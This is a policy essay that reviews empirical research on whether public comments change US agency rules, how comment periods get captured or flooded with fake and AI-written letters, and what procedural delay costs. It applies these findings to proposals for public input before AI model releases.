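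A law could deal with some surprises by reopening comment whenever a model has an important ability that the standard does not cover, but someone would have to notice the ability first. If only the developer and a government examiner saw the test results, the public would depend on them to admit that the standard had a gap. Public input on general rules therefore works better if developers also publish a summary of each model's test results before release, even if nobody takes comments on the summary.

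### Panels that bind nobody

The other main objection is that a company that runs a panel still holds the power, because it chooses the questions, interprets the answers and decides what to do with them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, criticizes Anthropic's constitution more broadly, arguing that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. The company also remains the one that decides, and adding a public panel would give the document better sources without changing that.

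*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Independence would protect such an assembly from a company that wanted a convenient answer, but it would not by itself oblige any company or government to act on the assembly's conclusions.

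An agency could combine ordinary rulemaking with a panel of randomly selected people. It would propose a testing standard, open a docket for anyone to comment, and pay the panel to study the proposal and write a report for the docket. The panel would include people who never write to agencies. The agency could reject the panel's advice, but it would have to explain why in public and answer well-supported criticisms or risk losing in court.

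## Whether public comments change decisions

Public comment on general AI standards or single releases is useful only if it changes what decision-makers do. Some people who have worked inside agencies doubt that it does. In 1992 Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared notice and comment to "Kabuki theater". *When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro 2013) tested this criticism. If Elliott was right, a comment period would delay a model's release without making the model safer.

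People in this debate often confuse three claims: that agencies answer comments, that comments change the text of rules, and that the changes make the rules better. An agency can answer comments without changing anything, as the Council on Environmental Quality did when it withdrew its NEPA regulations. It can also make a rule worse in response to comments, for instance by exempting a firm that doesn't deserve it. Researchers have measured fairly well whether agencies answer comments and, with difficulty, whether comments change rules, but they have barely measured whether the changes improve the rules.

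### Studies of a few rules at a time

Early researchers had to read everything themselves, so they covered few rules. In Shapiro's summary of this work, Marissa Golden (1998) reviewed 11 rules from three agencies and found that comments were unlikely to produce significant changes, although agencies did seem to make a change when commenters agreed it was needed. William West (2004) examined 42 rules, of which 16 changed significantly and none fundamentally. West could not tell whether comments had caused those changes, and thought that comments came too late to be of much use. Susan Webb Yackee (2006), however, studied 40 low-profile rules at four agencies and concluded that interest groups' comments often affect the final text.

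Shapiro studied whether agencies respond more to comments when more is at stake. Two research assistants read the preambles, or official explanations, of 12 final rules that each had an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. The subjects ranged from construction cranes to cigarette warnings. The assistants recorded 708 issues commenters raised and found that agencies agreed with the commenters on 42% of them.

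Shapiro reports that agencies made changes on 42% of issues. This is slightly too high, because on about one in eleven of the issues where the agency agreed, it left the rule alone, either because it thought the proposal already dealt with the point or because the law did not allow the change. Agencies agreed with 54% of requests to clarify confusing language and 38% of requests to change the substance. An issue that several people raised got a longer reply than one raised by a single person, but was no more likely to succeed.

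Agencies agreed with only 14% of legal objections, most of which attacked a whole rule or a large part of it. Shapiro points out that this figure may be misleading. If a comment convinced an agency that it had no power to regulate, the agency would withdraw the proposal, and there would be no final rule to study. Any study that compares proposals with final rules therefore misses comments that stopped a rule altogether.

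The 42% also comes from the agencies' own accounts of what they did. Shapiro suggests that agencies may propose more than they want so they can give some of it up and look responsive.

### How the DOCKET researchers matched comments to rules

Language models have since let researchers study comments in bulk. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. That total overstates the evidence on whether comments matter, because 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the researchers had not yet run their full matching procedure on those. Most of the matching results rest on about 8.3 million readable comments from regulations.gov, the government's main website for comments.

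The matching worked in four steps:

1. A language model split each rule into provisions, meaning single statements of what someone must, may or must not do. It found about 302,000 provisions in proposed rules and 374,000 in final ones.
2. Software grouped nearly identical comments, so that 50,000 copies of a campaign letter counted once.
3. Another model split the comments into separate claims. For example, it divided a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union on a Homeland Security privacy rule into five claims, one of which was that an exemption could stop people from seeing or correcting their records. It also split the agencies' published replies into separate responses.
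4. Software searched for claims that were close in meaning to a provision or a response. A small model scored the likely pairs, and a language model decided which of the higher-scoring ones were real matches.

The researchers checked this procedure against the FCC's 2017 decision on internet regulation, which, unusually, cited individual comments by number. It found 88% of about 1,200 known matches. One researcher also checked a sample of the models' labels by hand and agreed with 97 of the 102 that they could judge, although seeing the model's answer first makes it easier to agree.

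### What the percentages measure

Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. In the remaining cases they mostly acknowledged the comment without taking a side, or their position was unclear.

These figures are shares of the comments that got an answer. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to any response. Counting each group of identical letters once raises the rate to between about 27% and 87%, depending on the agency. Even so, a commenter has much less than a one-in-four chance of reading that the agency agrees with them.

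To find out whether comments changed the text, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a provision that the agency had added or modified between the proposal and the final rule. They then used a language model to judge how the provision related to the comment.

| | Modified provisions (800 pairs) | Added provisions (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| The final rule uses the commenter's wording | 10.8% | 26.0% |
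| The final rule deals with the concern in the agency's own words | 11.8% | 32.0% |
| No sign of influence, or the agency rejected the suggestion | 77.4% | 42.0% |

The percentages are shares of pairs, and every pair involves a provision that the agency had already decided to change or add. The 10.8% is therefore not the share of comments that succeed or the share of changes that commenters wrote. Spangher and colleagues blur the difference between pairs and changes by writing that agencies adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time when they rewrite provisions.

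The sample also excludes commenters who asked in vain for a change to a provision that the agency kept, and those who persuaded the agency to drop a provision. In the rules where the researchers could compare the proposed and final versions, agencies kept about 49% of the proposed provisions, dropped 43% and modified 8%. Including the excluded commenters could raise or lower the success rate.

The higher figure for added provisions makes sense, since an agency that adds a provision after the comment period has often learned of a gap in its proposal. But the figure is based on only 52 of the 200 pairs, so chance could have shifted it by about six percentage points either way.

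### Why matching text doesn't prove influence

One of the closest matches in the sample illustrates the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace that it could activate on weekdays with seven days' notice. A commenter argued that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year.

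The commenter hadn't asked for that limit and may have taken the number from the government's plans. If so, the comment and the final rule match because they share a source. The comment may also have led the agency to turn an estimate into a binding promise, and the text fits both explanations.

An agency can also change a provision because its own engineers found a mistake, because the White House asked for a change, or because a company complained in a private meeting. To isolate the effect of comments, a researcher would need to know what the agency would have done without them.

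The best evidence that comments influence rules comes from comparing agencies' replies to comments with the text of the final rules. The commenter's wording appeared in the final rule 74% of the time when the agency wrote that it agreed with the comment, and 2.6% of the time when it disagreed. Coincidence is unlikely to explain such a large difference. However, an agency may credit a commenter for a change it had already planned, so the 74% probably includes some changes that would have happened anyway.

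The labels are also uncertain. A human checker who could not see the model's answers confirmed borrowed wording in 80% of the cases where the model had found it. The checker also found shared wording in most of the cases that the model had put in other categories. The model may have missed real borrowing, or the checker may have found shared wording more easily because the researchers had highlighted it.

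### Answers that change nothing

Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) gives a gloomier impression. Love examined what happened when agencies cited comments in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. For about two-thirds of the citations, the agency made no change to the binding text in response, according to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026).

Love's finding that two-thirds of citations came with no change implies that about a third came with one, which is close to the other results. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies at least partly agreed with 36% of the comments they answered, and Shapiro found agreement with 38% of substantive requests. The three figures measure different things, so their similarity may be partly coincidence. But they all suggest that when an agency discusses a commenter's point, the commenter has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a change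 or at least partial agreement.

Fan and Yao's own study raises the harder question of how much of the change in a rule is related to comments. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring those that had drawn a lot of attention, and used a language model to match about 70,000 comments to individual obligations. They could extract proposed obligations from 29 of the rulemakings, for a total of 12,243 obligations.

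Commenters addressed only 684 of these 12,243 obligations, or 5.6%, yet the EPA revised about half of the total. Even if it had revised every obligation that drew a comment, nearly nine in ten of its revisions would have been to obligations that drew none. The true share may be lower, because the software considered only comments worded fairly similarly to an obligation and probably missed some. But the gap is so large that other causes, such as White House review, lawsuits and the agency's own reconsideration, must account for many of the revisions.

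Still, the EPA revised heavily discussed obligations more often, changing 69.0% of those that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. This may be partly because controversial rules change more in general. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87. Their data therefore fit anything from a small negative relationship to a strong positive one.

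Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made little difference to whether the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations that drew at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporter, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations drew both and are counted in each group. The result still counts against the idea that agencies tally opinions and follow the majority.

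Fan and Yao also tested how well software can tell a real change from an editorial one. Their program had compared the wording of each proposed obligation with the final version and classed very similar sentences as light edits. The researchers then read 116 heavily discussed obligations themselves and classed only 15 as light edits, compared with the program's 58. Changing a deadline from 30 days to 90 alters only one number in a sentence but can matter a great deal to a company.

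Counts of changes depend just as much on method. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32% of proposed obligations survived in recognisable form, while most of the others seemed to disappear. Fan and Yao used a program that allowed for more rewording and found that the EPA had dropped fewer than 2% of the obligations in their sample. The studies cover different rules and agencies, but much of the gap probably comes from Leahey's stricter test, which, as Leahey acknowledges, can count a thoroughly rewritten obligation as lost. In Leahey's study, survival ranged from about 57% of proposed obligations at the Treasury to about 19% at the Department of the Interior, and Leahey writes that the data do not identify why agencies differed.

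### Whether the changes are improvements

None of these researchers measured whether comments made rules better. To do that, they would have to follow rules for years and compare injuries, costs or later corrections with what the original proposals would have produced. A commenter getting the change they asked for is poor evidence that the rule improved, because the change might help that commenter and harm everyone else.

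Indirect evidence suggests that comments carry useful information. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, note that regulators don't face re-election and so have no obvious reason to please commenters. Their review of comments on major financial rules found that most simply offered information, while few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the commission responded more to high-quality comments than to members with powerful positions, such as committee chairs. Both findings fit the view that agencies look for good arguments, although an agency may also cite a good argument to support what it already wanted to do.

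An experiment in the DOCKET study also suggests that comments add something. Spangher and colleagues had five language models criticise proposed rules from 558 proceedings. With basic instructions, the models' criticisms covered only 27% to 40% of the points that people had made. Telling the models to write from seven viewpoints, such as a labour union's, raised this to 60% at best. About 6% of human claims drew on personal experience, compared with under 1% of the claims from one model, GPT-5 mini. People also opposed proposals outright far more often.

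A developer that asked one of these models to predict objections to a release would probably have missed many objections. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5, the strongest one tested, is well behind the best models of late 2026. Some of the points the models missed may also have been weak.

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposal, when they most need outside information and are most open to alternatives. Comments on a published proposal can still correct the details, but an agency that picked the wrong approach is unlikely to start again.

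### What would carry over to an AI release

A federal rule can have hundreds of provisions, so a commenter who loses the main argument may still win a longer deadline or a narrower definition. A model release involves one main decision, whether to ship, delay or restrict the model, and smaller ones about who gets access first, which requests the model refuses and what warnings the documentation includes.

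The evidence from rulemaking suggests that comments would affect smaller decisions more often. A nurse might ask the developer to state that it never tested the model on children's doses, which is similar to the clarifications that agencies accepted 54% of the time. Asking the developer to withhold the model, as a union might, is closer to asking an agency to withdraw a whole rule. The studies don't measure how often comments lead to withdrawal, because they exclude withdrawn rules.

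The developer would also be more committed to its plan than most agencies are to theirs. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has paid for the computing power and the staff who trained it. It needs sales to recover that money, though in theory past spending should not affect its decision, and it may have promised customers a release date. The company can rewrite a user guide in an afternoon, or limit access for a few weeks and lose some sales, but removing a dangerous ability from the model may require more training. Comments that call for easy changes would therefore have a better chance than equally good comments that call for difficult ones.

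Decisions to deploy an AI system may be closer to reviews of individual projects than to rules. R Street Institute's *Bureaucracy's latest challenge* describes research by Eckerd on three such reviews. The administrators saw environmental risk as something to manage, while residents thought about the danger to themselves and whether the risk was fairly distributed. Most of the administrators were technical specialists who probably had no training in dealing with the public, and many of their replies merely acknowledged receiving a comment. A developer's safety engineers could easily make the same mistake with people who object to bearing a risk at all, however small the engineers think it is.

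In *Do Notice and Comment Periods' Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026), the Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford says that comment only works if decision-makers "have not already made up their minds". The council that accredits American law schools recently considered repealing its diversity standard, Standard 206, and most commenters asked it not to. Ford suspects that most council members had already made up their minds because they wanted to placate the Trump administration, but allows that the commenters' arguments may have failed to persuade them. Developers might also make up their minds in advance if the law left them to judge comments on their own products.

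A developer that faced no court review would probably accept fewer substantive objections than agencies do. It could also copy agencies' tactics. Political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and set short timetables, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. A developer could obscure its release plan with technical detail, or announce a wider release than it intended and then present limits it had already planned as a response to the public.

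Some of these tactics would be easier to detect if the developer published a dated release plan before the comment period. The plan would need details such as which customers get access in which week and what test result would delay the launch, so that journalists and researchers could compare it with what the developer did.

AI also offers a way to measure improvement that rulemaking lacks. Suppose pharmacists comment that a model confuses two drugs with similar names, and the developer retrains it. An outside evaluator could put the same questions to both versions and count the errors, including any new ones. The developer would have to keep the earlier version and give the evaluator access to both.

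## Who takes part, and how comment periods are captured or flooded

If comments change some decisions, it matters who writes them. Anyone may comment on a federal docket, but commenters are rarely representative of the people a decision affects. Businesses file many of the detailed comments, organised campaigns generate large numbers of short ones, and plenty of people with a lot at stake file nothing.

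### Business influence before and during the comment period

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of commenters rose. Earlier researchers had mostly found no bias towards business.

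More recent work on financial regulation finds a similar pattern. *Comments that Count* examines letters from public companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission about corporate governance. Most of the letters favoured managers, and the commission was more likely to cite these letters in its final rules than letters from other people. The commission may have been biased towards companies, or companies may be able to afford to write better letters.

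The imbalance often starts before the comment period opens. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution from sources such as boat building and coke ovens. Industry filed more than 81% of the comments on an average rule and took part in every proceeding, while public interest groups took part in 48% of them.

The EPA had also logged its earlier informal contacts, although the law did not require it to. Before it published a proposal, it had an average of 84 with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and giving it to the agency before the agency had really started work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact".

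The EPA had good reasons to talk to these companies, which knew how their own equipment worked. Wagner and colleagues also had to make a large assumption to measure influence. The agency seldom named the commenters behind a change, so they credited industry with every change that weakened a rule and public interest groups with every change that strengthened one. The number of industry comments rose and fell with the number of weakening changes, which gives the assumption some support.

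AI policy has already followed the same pattern, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft of the federal review framework that the public still cannot read. In a proceeding on a single model, the developer would have an even greater advantage because it would write the proposal. But other businesses might disagree with it. Its customers would usually want the model soon, while its rivals would gain from a delay, and their engineers could find real faults in the safety tests. Business comments might therefore include a useful debate between experts, but they probably wouldn't discuss groups such as tenants or schoolchildren.

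### Information capture

Wendy Wagner, who led the air pollution study, had already offered an explanation for this kind of imbalance in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). The paper defines information capture as using excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulation.

Capture can begin with the agency's duty to consider everything people submit during the comment period, however long or badly organised. A company that leaves an argument out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later, so it includes every argument it might need. The agency also writes longer proposals and explanations to protect itself from lawsuits. A small environmental group must read all of this before it can write anything useful, and eventually it can no longer afford to. The agency's overstretched staff may then be the only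 people checking the company's figures.

Information capture can happen without bribery or any intent to shut people out. Wagner argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure, because the law gives people reasons to submit too much and almost none to be brief. A law requiring AI developers to disclose their test results could have the same problem. A developer could publish 2,000 pages, leave nothing out, and still make it very hard for a patients' group to find the half-page on medical errors.

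Spangher and colleagues think the DOCKET data support this theory. About 63% of industry's claims concerned economic costs and benefits, and about 67% of law firms' claims concerned legal authority. Agencies have to deal with both kinds of argument. Individuals spread their claims across the environment, health, fairness and many other subjects. But these figures show only that businesses and lawyers specialise. To show that they exhaust everyone else, researchers would need evidence that groups drop out as proceedings grow longer and more technical.

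### Comments on AI policy

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in AI policy. They analysed 2,664 of the comments filed in 40 federal dockets on AI, including proposed rules and requests for information, and used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. If businesses were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have cited more of it than other commenters' did.

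Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the view that public comments alone produce information capture.

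The word "alone" matters because AI companies can also influence officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. Companies may also file short letters and leave the legal argument to their trade associations. The associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

The method also makes the finding a weak test of Wagner's theory, because Wagner is worried about volume and the method compares comments of equal length. The researchers also left out reports and other documents attached to comments. If a company sent a ten-page letter with 400 pages of studies, they would have counted only the letter. And a comment with few citations can still be hard to check if it relies on figures that only the company has. The researchers could not test whether the comments influenced regulators, partly because many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

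A larger limit is that the results mainly describe people and organisations that write long letters. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 of 13,698 comments because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of the removed comments, and most of the others were form letters. Removing them was reasonable for a study of citations, since short comments seldom cite anything.

The researchers also removed near-duplicates. Their example is two almost identical letters, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers could lose work because of AI models without using one themselves, and both complained that technology companies had fed their work into AI systems "without our consent or any compensation" and were selling the results to their clients.

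### Fake comments and mass campaigns

The best-known flood of comments came in 2017, when the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging more for faster access to them. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

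A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of the fake public comments on net neutrality in 2017, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. A 19-year-old college student produced another 7.7 million, and the rest came from unknown sources. Law & Crime reports that about 8.5 million fake comments used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge. A supporter of net neutrality could therefore appear in the public record as an opponent.

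Because agencies do not count comments as votes, the fakes may have had little direct effect on the decision. Spangher and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that agencies can filter out such floods. But officials still have to find the real objections among the copies, and people who learn that four-fifths of a docket was fake have less reason to trust the procedure or take part in the next one.

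Most mass comment campaigns, in which one group organises many identical or nearly identical comments, are legitimate. The people who send these comments usually mean what they say, even if somebody else wrote it. The EPA received more than a million comments on a 2014 proposal about which waters federal law protects, and about 90% were identical campaign letters, according to Brookings.

Steven Balla and colleagues studied how the EPA treated these campaigns in 21 rules it proposed between 2012 and 2016, according to a summary by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. They compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations wrote for themselves. For each, they checked whether the requested changes matched the changes the EPA made in five respects, such as which businesses the rule covered and when those businesses had to comply.

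| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| The EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA referred to it | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

In 19% of cases, a campaign's requests matched the final changes in all five respects, and in 54% they matched in none. As with the text matches in the DOCKET study, even a full match does not show that the campaign caused the changes.

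The difference between 26% and 42% is also hard to interpret. The campaign letters averaged 223 words and contained little evidence, which probably hurt their chances. But advocates of regulation mostly used campaigns to demand stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for later deadlines or lighter requirements, which may be easier to grant. Large campaigns did not always succeed, and half of all campaigns had 408 submissions or fewer.

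The law professor Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should still take large numbers of short comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. This argument is stronger when the decision depends on values. A million letters can show that many people object to a model that imitates dead relatives, but not whether a model can help someone hack a power station. Even when the decision depends on values, an organiser with a large mailing list can make a minority view look popular.

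### Comments written and sorted by AI

Form-letter campaigns are easy to detect because the letters look alike. A campaign can now use a language model to write a million letters, each with its own structure, vocabulary and invented anecdote. Software that looks for near-identical text would miss most of them. In May 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill on managing public comments, as part of a wider discussion in Washington about computer-generated submissions.

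The DOCKET study's experiment with language models shows why officials may find these letters hard to recognise. Spangher and colleagues found that 65% to 82% of the models' styles and ways of arguing matched those of a real commenter on the same proposal, but only about 18% to 30% of their specific points did. The models could produce a convincing comment that didn't reflect what people who dealt with the problem would want to say.

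The researchers also checked whether the models' comments agreed with human comments on the same issue. Most models' comments agreed most with those from government or industry and least with those from labour unions. GPT-4o mini's comments agreed with 68% of government bodies' points but only 38% of unions' points. Subject matter explained part of the gap, as about three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Union positions were also relatively unpopular with other human commenters, so the gap was not entirely due to the models.

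Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance more than its arguments, and the GPT models' agreement with real unions moved by only a few percentage points. The gap between industry and unions was much smaller in GPT-5, which agreed with 68% of industry's points and 61% of unions', and newer models may have narrowed it further. A union that gives a model its own accident reports will also get a better comment than one that asks for a letter about safety.

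AI could reduce information capture by helping a small group search a 2,000-page docket in minutes, or by helping someone who speaks little English write a clear comment. But companies can use the same tools to write more. If each side files ten times as many distinct and plausible arguments, officials will need AI to read them.

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. For *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. All four told supporters from opponents with average accuracies of about 93% to 96%. They differed much more when they sorted the comments by main argument. One model found an average of 137 themes and another found 237, although some of that difference may reflect choice of words.

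An official who reads only one model's summary could miss an objection that another model would have listed. A person who reviewed 40 of the comments alongside the models' labels often noticed interpretations that none of the models had suggested. Such omissions would be a particular problem if a developer used its own model to summarise objections to its next model. An outside group could run the comments through several models and have people read the ones the models disagree on.

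### People who don't comment

Better writing tools and better filters don't help people who never hear about a proposal. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) studied five federal proposals on climate and energy that drew 88,925 comments. Individuals sent 98% of them, but the vast majority of those were identical copies from organised campaigns, and most individuals' comments contained little about the writer's own circumstances.

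Some barriers to taking part are practical. Few people read the Federal Register, and a notice in English may not reach those who mainly speak another language. Other barriers come from the kinds of argument the procedure favours. Holm and Goodwin use a distinction that the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny drew in 1995 between technical arguments, arguments about balancing competing interests, and arguments based on a community's history and experience. Ordinary people mostly argue from experience, but judges generally fault an agency only for ignoring the other two kinds of argument, so officials who want their rule to survive in court have less reason to respond to arguments from experience.

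The people affected by a general-purpose model are harder for officials to locate than the neighbours of a power station. Such a model may have hundreds of millions of users in many countries, and it also affects people who have never used it, including artists whose work went into its training data, tenants whose landlords use it to screen applications, and workers whose employers think it can replace them. People who live beside the data centres may care strongly about their water supply even if they have no interest in the model.

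The term "affected community" would be almost useless if it covered all of these people. An open invitation would also mostly attract the wrong people. If a model had 500 million users and one in 10,000 of them commented, the developer would receive 50,000 comments, more than three times as many as Tran and colleagues collected from all 40 AI dockets. Most would probably come from enthusiasts and annoyed customers, and the screened tenants might not know that a model had read their applications.

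A more workable approach is to define affected communities by how the model could harm or help them. A notice could list the uses the developer expects and the people each use would affect. For medical use, these might be patients, nurses and relatives who look after patients at home. For hiring, they would include applicants as well as employers. Officials could then check the docket to see which of the listed groups had not commented.

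The developer should not write this list alone, because it could leave out its critics or fail to foresee an important use. People who think they belong on the list need a way to add themselves. The list may still be incomplete, since some effects will appear only after release, but naming groups lets officials check which ones have commented. If officials simply invite "the public", they can count 50,000 comments from users as a success even when other affected groups are missing.

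### What might help

Identity checks are the most obvious response to fake comments, but the website would have to contact each named person and ask whether they sent the comment. Confirming only that the name belongs to a real person would not have stopped the fake comments submitted under real people's names in 2017. A real person could still submit an AI-written letter, but that seems no worse than submitting one written by a campaign group.

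Identity checks may also deter an employee who knows about a hidden fault from commenting, if their employer could find out who they are. Most arguments, such as one pointing out a flaw in a test, can be judged with little regard to who makes them, but identity matters much more when someone claims to have seen a model harm a patient. A sensible system would accept anonymous arguments but ask for confidential proof of identity before relying on personal testimony.

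Wagner proposes countering information capture with filters that would make participants organise their information before submitting it. A developer might have to put its main findings in 20 pages, with links to the full results. The full record should stay available, because length limits could otherwise hide important details. Wagner also suggests that courts should defer more to an agency when participation by affected groups has been vigorous and balanced. That would give officials a reason to look for missing groups, but it would have no effect where a developer judged the comments itself and no court reviewed its answers.

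Outreach could bring in people who never see a notice. Officials could visit clinics and union meetings, provide interpreters, and turn what they hear into questions a developer can test. Holm and Goodwin recommend technical assistance for commenters and more room for arguments from experience. They also show how easily such efforts can be undone. In April 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to make participation easier for underserved communities, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statutory duty would be harder to remove.

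Random selection, as in the citizens' panels already described, is a good defence against flooding because a group cannot increase its share of the panel by sending more letters. But a random panel can easily miss a small group that suffers serious harm. If a model seriously harms one person in 10,000, a random panel of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone harmed. The panel's organisers would have to recruit some members from the groups most at risk, so they would again have to decide which groups those are.

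Funding representation is the most direct way to deal with the cost of taking part. Wagner suggests appointing advocates for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented. For an AI release, a levy on large developers could pay for a patients' group to hire a statistician, or for a tenants' union to hire an engineer to test the model. Neither the developer nor the official who decides on the release should choose who gets the money, since advocates who hope for another grant may be reluctant to offend them. An independent body could award multi-year grants and publish its reasons.

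Funding an advocate would probably do more good than strict identity checks. The evidence that organised businesses have more influence than other commenters is imperfect, but it is stronger than the evidence that fake comments have changed a rule. The advocate would still need enough time to read the documents and run tests, so a very short comment period would waste much of the money.

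## What delay costs, and how procedures can be shortened

Even a patients' group that can afford a statistician needs time to check a developer's test results, and people who would benefit from the model go without it in the meantime. How much they lose depends on how long the whole procedure takes. The comment period is often much shorter than the time agencies spend preparing a proposal, answering comments and protecting the decision against lawsuits.

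### How long environmental reviews take

The slowest procedure that AI policy might borrow is the full environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of them. The median time between the notice that opens a review and the final statement was 3.2 years from 2010 to 2018 and 2.8 years from 2019 to 2024. A few reviews took far longer, including 15 that lasted between 13 and 14 years.

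The often-quoted figure of 4.5 years comes from an earlier report by the Council on Environmental Quality (2018). It is the mean time to the agency's final decision, not to the final statement, and the slowest reviews raise it. The median in the same report was 3.6 years.

In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements. The council's figures are lower after that year than before it, but it is not clear that the deadline caused the decline.

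| Year the agency finished | Median time | Share finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

More than half of the fall in the median happened before the deadline existed, and agencies met the two-year mark as often in 2022 as in 2024. Agencies had also started many of the recent statements before Congress set the deadline. The council wrote in January 2025 that it was too early to measure the deadline's effect.

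The council estimates that about 99% of reviews end with an exemption or a document shorter than a full statement. Environmental assessments at the Department of Transportation took 9.6 months on average, but that figure leaves out the slowest ones because it covers only assessments started and finished between 2021 and 2023.

Public comment accounts for little of the time a review takes. A 45-day comment period on a draft is about 4% of a 2.8-year review. Agencies also take longer than required between the final statement and the decision. The council's old regulations required at least 30 days, but the median gap was 2.8 months.

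### What lawsuits add

Among 355 major transport and energy projects whose environmental studies finished between 2010 and 2018, 28% of those that needed an impact statement faced a lawsuit before construction. Nearly nine in ten of these cases included a claim under NEPA. Opponents took nearly two-thirds of the solar projects to court, compared with half of the pipelines and 31% of the transmission lines. These cases predate *Seven County*, so the rates may be lower in future.

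The threat of a lawsuit also slows projects that nobody sues over. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that most of the cost comes from what agencies and builders do to avoid losing in court, such as studying more alternatives than necessary. Bagley therefore expects time limits to help little, because deadlines don't make judges less demanding.

Faster reviews may even increase the risk of a lawsuit. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to be sued as other agencies. But this may be due more to the Forest Service's work than to its speed, since logging on public land draws opposition however long the agency studies it.

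Analysts still disagree about how much environmental law delays projects overall. Bagley thinks it substantially hinders building but says nobody can reliably measure the effect, partly because researchers cannot count the projects that companies never proposed. An analysis for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Both could be right, since a review can add a year to a project that a lack of money would have delayed anyway.

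These findings suggest that lawmakers designing procedures for AI should worry less about whether the comment period lasts 30 or 45 days than about who can sue over the responses to comments.

### Whether procedure has slowed rulemaking

Estimates of how long rules take depend heavily on which rules they include and what starting date they use. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the EPA. frtracker.app's *Regulatory Velocity*, an unofficial tracker, gives a median of 168 days from proposal to final rule for 100 recent rules. It looks back only 24 months, so it may miss slower rules.

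A 60-day comment period would take up about 7% of the 2.5 years spent on a major regulation, but more than a third of the 168 days spent on a quick, routine rule.

Since the early 1990s, many law professors have argued that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that added procedure has made it slow and rigid. In a 1992 article, Thomas McGarity argued that courts, presidents and Congress had each added demands since the mid-1970s, until agencies could no longer issue necessary rules in a reasonable time and looked for ways to avoid rulemaking.

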